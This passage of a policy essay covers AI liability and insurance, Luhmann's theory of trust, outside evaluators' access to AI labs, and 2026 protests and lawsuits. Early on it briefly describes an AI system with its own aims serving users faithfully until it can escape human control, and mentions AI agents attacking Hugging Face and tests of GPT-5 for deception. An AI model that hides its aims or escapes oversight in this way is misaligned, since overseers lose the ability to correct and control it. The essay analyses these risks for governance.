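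Labs might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil accepts this, and would set damages according to how closely the two kinds of accident are linked. He also concedes that his scheme works poorly if decision-makers expect few warnings. His article in Noema describes how an AI system with its own aims might give little warning, serving its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he says that courts couldn't feasibly hold a leading lab responsible for harm done by rivals it had provoked into rushing.

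The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but it is hard to put a price on. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what its agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when the study came out in September. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of cleaning up but would not reflect what the same agents might have done to a hospital.

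### Price-Anderson

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the companies could owe and made them arrange in advance to pay up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the present system, which has two layers of cover:

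- Each nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge.

Together these come to about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. Above that the companies owe nothing, and Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims. The act does not specify where the money would come from. Payment could also be slow. Owners can be required to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

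In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Victims also know whom to sue, because the owner is liable even if a supplier's part failed. They have few other ways to recover their losses, since every ordinary American property policy excludes nuclear accidents.

Critics call the act a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for insurance against its worst accidents. Supporters call it a guarantee that victims will be paid, and sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Both are right, but they compare the act with different alternatives. Without the cap on liability, an owner worth $100 billion would owe far more after a very bad accident, so for that owner the act is a subsidy. If an owner worth $5 billion had the same accident, the act would give victims more than three times what they could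 get by bankrupting the owner. Bhopal's victims had no such fund, and their government settled for $470 million after more than four years.

A guarantee doesn't require a cap, however. Japan makes nuclear operators carry insurance but leaves them liable without limit. After Fukushima, TEPCO didn't have enough money to pay, and the Japanese government had to step in. Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. But TEPCO remained liable for the full amount, whereas Price-Anderson would cap liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States at $47.8 billion.

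No American accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The largest payout, after Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. So the system can pay for small accidents, but the $16 billion pool and Congress's willingness to add to it are untested.

### A nuclear system for AI?

Several papers propose adapting the nuclear arrangement to AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would make labs strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe, and require them to insure against it. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) recommends compulsory private insurance, then an industry pool, then federal cover for the largest losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the labs, which would set standards and review incidents. Trout works for a company that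 insures AI, so he has an interest in the market growing, though he finished some of this research before joining the company.

The labs' pool would have few members. If five labs each put up $100 billion, it would hold $500 billion, or 1% of the harm in the invented example. Deciding when the pool should pay would also be harder than it is for nuclear accidents. CSIS points out that about a hundred reactors operate in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses have built the same AI model into their own systems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) likewise predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A radiation leak is easier to recognise than a pattern of bad medical advice that came partly from a model and partly from the clinic using it.

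Those problems are manageable for break-ins and other accidents with a clear source. A $20 billion pool could compensate the victims of most such accidents, and each lab would have a financial reason to object when another was careless, as nuclear operators do.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Most business liability policies date from before generative AI or don't mention it, so insurers may already be covering AI harms that they never priced. They have begun to withdraw that cover. The Insurance Services Office, an industry body, issued standard exclusions that insurers can add to their policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance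 Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the organization's forms are the basis for about 82% of American property and casualty policies.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI from coverage in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and one large applicant, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its permission. But in July the Insurance Services Office confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

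The insurers have a reasonable excuse. They can cover house fires because few houses burn at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. They also can't easily see how a customer is using AI. But someone injured by a small company's AI system can sue the company, win, and discover that it has neither insurance nor enough money to pay. The company could try to recover the money from the lab, but OpenAI's standard business terms limit most customer claims to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The victim never signed those terms and can sue the lab directly, but would then have to prove that the lab, rather than the company, was at fault.

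The labs are also underinsured. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying pirated books, five times OpenAI's reported maximum. OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the money is still the lab's, and the captive's managers answer to the lab. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore proposes that compulsory catastrophe cover should not come from a captive alone.

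Specialist insurers now sell AI policies of up to $50 million, and according to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. More cover wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks.

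### Laws and court cases

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made labs and other companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It would therefore help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but not someone denied a loan by a biased system.

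Two US bills, neither of which Congress has passed, would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers published enough technical information. Since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument in a Canadian tribunal, suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistaken advice. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. Both places treat the loss as a result of the company's decision to use AI.

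Courts have so far said little about what a lab owes to strangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and accepted that the app could count as a product for her claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could establish what the company should have done. The parents of a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. Both boys used the products themselves, but Derek Mobley is suing over software he didn't choose. He says Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than a hundred jobs, and in May 2025 a judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty.

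Anthropic's payment to authors is much larger than anything these claimants are likely to get, partly because American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, which meant the authors didn't have to prove what they had lost. Someone who lost her savings to an AI-written message would have to trace the message to a model and show that the lab should have prevented it.

### Harms that no payment can repair

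Damages for a death go to the victim's relatives or estate, so they don't compensate the person who died. The $50 trillion in the invented example could represent five million deaths at $10 million each, which is close to the value American agencies use for a life. The lab's $500 billion would come to $100,000 per death. The lab would pay less for a disaster large enough to kill the relatives too, or to close the courts, than for a smaller one, and it would pay nothing after human extinction.

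Liability can still discourage such a disaster beforehand, which is the purpose of Weil's near-miss damages. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, the risks that labs create for other people, and leaves the choice of precautions to the labs, which know their models best. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's case is strong for harms that a lab can afford to pay for, but his opponents have the better argument about the largest harms. Near-miss damages depend on a near miss happening before the disaster, which it may not, and on a lab's leaders taking a distant lawsuit seriously while they race competitors.

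The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have the advantage over liability when a defendant couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. An AI catastrophe meets both conditions, so someone must be able to stop a dangerous release. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 asked a court to do that.

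## Trust among people who cannot decide

Lawsuits take years, and most begin only after somebody has been hurt. Meanwhile, people outside the labs have to live with what the labs decide. Luhmann's account of trust gives a reason to doubt that public distrust of AI is a problem to solve, though companies and governments often treat it as one.

### Trust needs an alternative

In his essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988), Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust, two ways of relying on something that could let you down. A man out for a Sunday walk has confidence that no car will leave the road and hit him. He hardly thinks about the risk, and he has no practical alternative to accepting it, since he can't stay indoors for ever. A woman who buys a used car shows trust, because she knows it may turn out to be a bad one and could walk away. If things go wrong, the man will blame the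 driver, while the woman will partly blame herself for having believed the dealer.

Trust therefore applies to risk, and confidence to danger. One person can be in both positions towards the same lab. If she asks its chatbot to summarise a contract she could have read herself, she is trusting the chatbot. She has no choice about the lab's next training run, so she can at most have confidence that it will go well.

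Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is "meaningless" to expect people who are merely subject to AI decisions to trust AI. As citizens, though, these people can question the institutions that use it. For example, a student at a university where everyone uses AI tools to read and write can ask whether the teaching is still any good.

This conclusion is right about trust as something people do, but in everyday English trust is also an opinion. Someone can think a company is honest or dishonest without dealing with it, and that opinion can be well or badly founded. Luhmann thought confidence could become trust if people gained a way out of the relationship. Elections partly give voters that option with governments. A lab that wanted the public's trust in his sense would have to give people outside it some power to refuse.

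### The case for healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues use the term "healthy distrust" for a person's justified caution towards a particular use of AI. They return to the insurer that scores its customers' health. Even if independent agencies have certified the scoring system against every official requirement, a customer may be right to distrust it, because the insurer earns more if the scores are too high, because she can't see how the system calculated her score, or because she thinks a machine should never make such a decision. Better engineering alone would remove few of these reasons.

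The opposing view is that distrust does harm. Gallup, the polling company, writes that public trust "is closely tied to adoption and use". A patient who refuses a good diagnostic tool may die as a result. The psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review partly supports both views. In experiments, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But distrust also leads people to reject correct information, and a settled belief that others are out to exploit you contributes to belief in conspiracy theories.

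The argument that people lose out by distrusting AI works best for those who can choose whether to use it. A patient who could use the tool loses something by refusing it, but a tenant gains nothing by trusting the chatbot her landlord uses on her letters. Her distrust may even help her, if it makes her ask the landlord for his reasons. Distrust like hers can still harm other people, because if the public distrusts every lab equally, a lab that spends money on safety gets no more credit than one that doesn't.

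The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people should aim to place their trust well, rather than to trust more. Healthy distrust fits that aim as long as evidence can change it. The customer's suspicion that the insurer profits from high scores should weaken if a law prevents it from doing so. No evidence about the system would change the customer's objection to machines making the decision, but that is a moral objection to the practice, and it would be clearer to call it one.

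### What Americans think of AI, the labs and the government

Pollsters use "trust" in the everyday sense, so they don't distinguish it from confidence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults published on 30 September, found that 74% had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. In Verasight's July survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they would mainly protect the public.

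Opinions of AI itself are a little better. Gallup found in 2025 that 40% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat and 20% fully, according to polls collected by Public Citizen (2026), one of the nonprofits now suing the labs. Trust in the federal government is also low. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, a Fox News poll from early 2026, found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in its ability to regulate AI properly.

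| What people were judging | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Gallup, US adults, 2025 | 60% distrust it somewhat or fully |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | 74% have little or no trust in them |
| Rules drafted by the industry | Verasight, 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | 43% say they mainly benefit the companies |
| Federal government's ability to regulate AI | Fox News, US registered voters, early 2026 | 63% lack faith in it |

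The questions differ too much to rank the three, but the answers show that distrusting the companies doesn't mean trusting the regulator. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

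Americans still want rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Many of the supporters would not have seen slower development as a sacrifice, so the result doesn't show that a large majority would give something up for safety. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 63% of respondents, or nearly three-quarters of the supporters, must therefore have both supported the standards and wanted a slowdown or a stop.

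Support for a pause depends heavily on the choices that pollsters offer. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion piece by Austin (2026), cites an American poll by The Wall Street Journal in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. The support for a pause is about twice the 30% who favoured stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, probably in part because Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown. Austin says the Journal's pause also covered the construction of data centres, so some of the 63% may have been objecting to noise from data centres near their homes.

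The finding that Americans want AI development to go more slowly is more reliable, because different pollsters have repeatedly found it. In the Associated Press poll, 64% called the pace "too fast" and 8% "too slow". It is harder to know how much Americans would give up for safety, because the pollsters didn't mention higher prices or a delayed medicine in any of these questions, and about half the respondents in the Associated Press poll thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation.

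The rest of the world depends on American companies but has no vote in the United States. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). The survey came before the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so opinion may have changed since.

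In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, and 37% trusted the United States. The US government has power over most of the leading labs, but people in other countries cannot vote in its elections.

### Using what you don't trust

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 66% of people used AI regularly, while 46% were willing to trust it. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, reported that use had risen while opinions of AI had worsened. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of the March respondents expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, 11 points more than a year earlier. The share was 53% the following September.

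Some of these people use AI without having to trust it much. A programmer can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works. Others use AI because an employer requires it. Many also feel in charge of the tools they use. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 79% said they controlled technology and 20% said it controlled them. A person can control her chatbot and still have no control over the company that made it.

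There is also little point in giving up AI over a danger that one person's refusal won't reduce. Suppose a user thinks the labs are recklessly risking everyone's lives. If she cancels her subscription, she loses a useful tool, and the chance of a catastrophe barely changes. She can use the product and support a pause without contradicting herself, just as a commuter can drive to work and vote for a petrol tax.

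### Why bad news counts for more

Research on nuclear power suggests that labs would be slow to win trust through a long record of good behaviour. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic described a study in which he and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

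Bad news affected trust far more than good news did. One pair of items differed only in what the county medical examiner found. When people near the plant were less healthy than average for the region, 50% of the students rated the effect on their trust at 6 or 7, compared with 18.3% when people there were healthier than average. Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident is a definite event, while safety consists mostly of nothing happening. People also tend to find the sources of bad news more believable, and those who already distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds.

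Only one of the good items had a substantial effect. It described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists that would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down if they thought it unsafe. Luhmann's theory would predict something close to this result, because this was the item that gave residents a way to refuse.

Students' guesses about how they would react to invented news are not strong evidence, as the surveys at Wellenberg showed. Later researchers found the same asymmetry, but with limits. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Perception as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) separated concrete events from general policies, which Slovic's list had mixed. Bad news outweighed good mainly when it concerned events, and more so in industries that people considered dangerous. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the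 Role of Prior Beliefs*, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) tested the effect with news about GM food in Britain, where many people were already sceptical. Bad news had more influence overall, but people's reactions also depended on what they already thought of GM food.

The labs are badly placed on both counts, because their bad news consists of events, such as a break-in on a particular date, and nearly three-quarters of Americans begin with little or no trust in the labs' leaders. But the later research means that low trust isn't inevitable. If prior attitudes affect how people interpret news, a lab with a better reputation could survive a bad incident more easily than Slovic's result implies. The more useful lesson for the labs may be Slovic's one successful item, a power to check and stop them, because it doesn't require the public to think well of them first.

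### "Don't trust us, check us"

The National Academies' *Lessons from Nuclear Waste Siting* (2022) records an American workshop at which Anne Bergmans of the University of Antwerp recalled that SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company that eventually won Östhammar's agreement to a repository, had a slogan similar to "don't trust us, check us". The historian Arne Kaijser told the same workshop that developers should encourage "informed mistrust" and that sceptics should have public money to investigate their concerns.

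Kaijser thought the independent funding mattered because the nuclear industry had paid for much of the research on geology and corrosion, which created a possible conflict of interest. He described how corrosion experts who knew nothing about nuclear power helped nuclear scientists see that radiation could cause corrosion, which they had neglected. Bergmans said paying for "counter-experts" had increased trust. But SKB succeeded only in towns that already had nuclear plants, so the Swedish case is better evidence that informed critics improve a project than that they can win over a hostile public.

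Outsiders have good reason to trust a check only if the people doing it can see the relevant evidence, are free to publish what they find, and can't be removed by the company for unwelcome findings. In late 2026, two labs gave outside assessors much more access than before.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). By its own account, OpenAI had previously let outside teams test early versions of its models, for example checking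 GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Six METR staff with employee-like access; other evaluators have less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who can publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI, for confidential information |
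| Who can end it | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's reports, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could redact them. A report METR published three weeks later showed how much the power to redact matters.

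### A verdict with most of the evidence missing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters to people outside the company because AI that helps build its successors could improve faster than anyone can test it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

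Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race, although the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports, and outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis without seeing the redacted evidence.

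The access still produced information the public would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the effect might be.

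METR has also disagreed with Anthropic more directly. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and said that it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This suggests that METR was doing more than lending the company its good name.

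Anthropic has likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't remove them. METR has no such power and depends on a lab's goodwill for future access. It could criticise a lab that ended the arrangement, and other people would notice, but a legal right to stay would protect it better. The Illinois audit requirement will provide some of that protection from 2028.

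Under these arrangements, the public mostly relies on the assessor instead of the lab. People outside the decision didn't choose METR either, so in Luhmann's terms they can have only confidence in it, rather than trust. They have better grounds for that confidence than they would for confidence in the lab, because METR has no product to sell and has publicly contradicted the lab. Their position would improve further if assessors they had some say in choosing, such as ones appointed by a parliament, could see the unredacted evidence.

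### A promise that Anthropic changed by itself

Outsiders can also rely on a company's promises about its future conduct, if the company can't easily drop them. Anthropic made a commitment to pause in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026 because its rivals were racing ahead, which shows how easily a company can drop such a promise.

*TIME*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the new policy still promises a delay, but only if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also promises more disclosure about risks. The change has some merit, because a lab that changes its policy openly is more honest than one that keeps the old wording and ignores it, and a rule written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated everything about the models of 2026.

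Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, though, so competition was not one of the surprises. The pressure to keep up with those rivals was the main reason outsiders might have wanted a promise to pause. A commitment that lapses when rivals speed up gives outsiders little assurance when they need it most. Anthropic was not unusual in this. *Do not accept* cites a count by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found in July 2026 that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

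One side of an ordinary contract can't release itself just because the terms have become expensive. The people Anthropic's promise was meant to protect had signed nothing, so the company could change the promise without their agreement. Labs could make such promises more reliable by giving someone else a say in changing them, for example through a contract to pause that an outside body could enforce in court. A lab that feared falling behind might still refuse to sign alone, but it could sign a contract that took effect only once its main rivals had signed too.

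## Protest by people outside the decision

People outside Anthropic couldn't make it keep its promise to pause, but they could object in public, and in 2026 many more did. Some marched, some went to court and some fought the data centres the labs need. Luhmann thought people protest because somebody else is making a decision that could hurt them. His theory explains what AI protesters ask for better than why so many appeared in September.

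### A demand that others must carry out

Luhmann devoted a chapter of *Risk* to protest movements, just after his chapter on decision-makers and the people they affect. He treats protest as communication that presupposes another side, which has to respond. In *Protest. Systemtheorie und soziale Bewegungen*, a handbook entry on Luhmann's essays about protest, Holzer (2012) explains that protesters need others to carry out their demands. Those others may be a government, a company or even a family, as when the women's movement took up the division of work at home.

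Luhmann also thought the subject of protest had changed. Older revolts were mostly about rulers who abused their power, and the socialist movement was about the unequal distribution of scarce goods. Environmental protesters added a refusal to be victims of other people's risky behaviour. In his terms, they were protesting against a danger that came from somebody else's decision.

Parliaments and administrations make binding decisions. Protesters can only raise topics for them to consider, and they need newspapers and broadcasters to report their protests to do so. The two largest London marches against AI in late 2026 both began outside the BBC and ended at Downing Street, where the prime minister works. The route fits this account, though many other London marches start in the same place.

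### Must protesters answer for the consequences?

Luhmann had limited sympathy for the protesters of his own time. "The Greens are completely right," he wrote in the 1980s, "one just can't listen to them." According to Holzer, he thought they relied on a "rhetoric of fear" and offered no real alternatives. Someone who demands the closure of a power station doesn't have to find the replacement electricity, and won't lose an election if the power fails.

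The economist Schönfelder (2019) argues in *Zur Anatomie von Protestbewegungen* that protesters hold everyone except themselves responsible for solving the problem, and that any solutions they propose are impracticable and mainly for show. In his view, they can't admit how complicated the problem is, because doubt would break up the movement. Schönfelder promises a value-free analysis but then accuses climate researchers of a kind of pact with the devil, which is a reason to discount some of his criticism. He concedes that protesters sometimes speak for people whose interests are hard to organise.

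The best defense of protesters who don't answer for the consequences is that they have no part in the decision. Designing a workable pause would require knowing what the labs are training and how well their safeguards work, and the labs keep most of that private. The labs don't fully answer for the consequences either, since none of them could pay for more than a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

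By this reply, protesters don't need a complete plan, but they can still be wrong about the harm their demands would do. Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK, a group that wants companies to stop developing more advanced AI. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that his group's demand is easier to meet than those of climate campaigners, because nobody has to stop using energy. But a pause could delay medical treatments. Miller may be right that a pause is worth this delay, but he can take the delay into account without being on OpenAI's board. Schönfelder's complaint about impracticable solutions applies less to PauseAI, because the group wants an international agency to regulate a global pause, which governments could enforce because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips.

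Protesters who gain power do have to answer for the consequences. The German Greens, who grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power. Waste from German reactors still had to come back from a reprocessing plant in France. In 2001 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, urged his party not to join protests against the trains carrying it to Gorleben, a storage site in northern Germany. In Luhmann's terms, Trittin was now taking a risk with the waste, while people living near the railway still faced a danger.

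### From two people to about a thousand

Miller and the organiser were the only people at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Later protests were much larger.

| Date | Organisers | Place or route | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK | Google DeepMind's office | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta | More than 300 |
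| 15 September 2026 | PauseAI UK | Downing Street | No figure |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI | The BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000, or "hundreds" |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | The BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds |

The crowd figures are uncertain because sources disagree. The February count comes from a press release by PauseAI (2026), while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Organisers seldom undercount their own marches, so the lower figure is more believable. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the 21 November crowd at about 1,000, but Haberler's Turkish news report *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) puts it in the hundreds. Campaigners had also marched in several cities on 14 November.

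Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the group within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about human extinction. Miller said that people suddenly understood the message when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, described what AI researchers feared. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links the Downing Street protest that followed to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%.

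Attendance at marches grew much less abruptly. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post by one of its organisers, attendance had been doubling about every seven months. A reader of the post, starting from the 300 marchers in February, projected 600 by October. The same rate gives:

300 × 2^(8.8/7) ≈ 720

for 21 November, 8.8 months after the February march. If 1,000 people came, that was roughly 40% above the earlier trend, and if the true number was 700, there was no acceleration at all. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up in September, 1,000 marchers would be a twentieth of them. Signing up costs almost nothing, so it measures worry better than it measures willingness to give up a Saturday.

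On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the deputy prime minister in all but title, said the British government needed to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries. Her statement committed the government to very little. Although the government doesn't control American labs, it has some power here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Extinction and present harms

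Two kinds of protesters marched together in February but separately in the autumn. PauseAI's supporters mostly fear a catastrophe. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who once hoped to find a way to extend human life. She now believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her studies on hold to volunteer for PauseAI.

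Pull The Plug, which led the March Against the Machines on 5 December, talks mainly about harms that it says are already happening. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, invasions of privacy, the use of copyrighted work to train models, and environmental damage. It invited people to march in groups for climate campaigners, anti-racists, trade unionists, LGBTQ+ people and students. Artists had been organising over copyright and jobs well before September, as IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) reported in June.

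| | PauseAI | Pull The Plug |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear or complaint | Losing control of more capable AI | Harm from AI already in use, and data-centre expansion |
| What it demands | A moratorium until safety is verifiable and democratic controls exist | Regulation and democratic oversight of AI |
| Who would have to act | Labs first, then governments by international agreement | Mainly the British government |

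These demands are compatible, but meeting one would do little for the other. A moratorium on new models wouldn't pay an illustrator whose pictures a lab has already used, or close a data centre that is already running. A copyright law wouldn't prevent an American lab from training a dangerous model. The marchers agree on enough to hold a joint march, though it would not be enough for a bill in parliament. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the February marchers that they did "not agree on everything" but had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

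Luhmann's account of the newer kind of protest fits PauseAI well, since its supporters refuse to be the possible victims of a risk the labs are taking. Many of Pull The Plug's complaints are closer to the older protests over unequal distribution, because they are about external costs that people already bear and about who gains and who loses. But both groups object to so few people making the decisions. Pull The Plug doesn't want governments and technology companies to have sole control of decisions about AI, and after its December march it held an assembly to discuss the results of a British citizens' assembly on AI.

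### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The many warnings in Anthropic's prospectus could also help their case.

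California's main law of this kind lets a court order a company to stop an "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice, but not to pay damages. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that the practice cost them money or property. This requirement is an obstacle for someone whose complaint is that she might die in a catastrophe, because she hasn't yet lost money or property. Nonprofits may be able to meet it, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends countering a practice can count as a loss.

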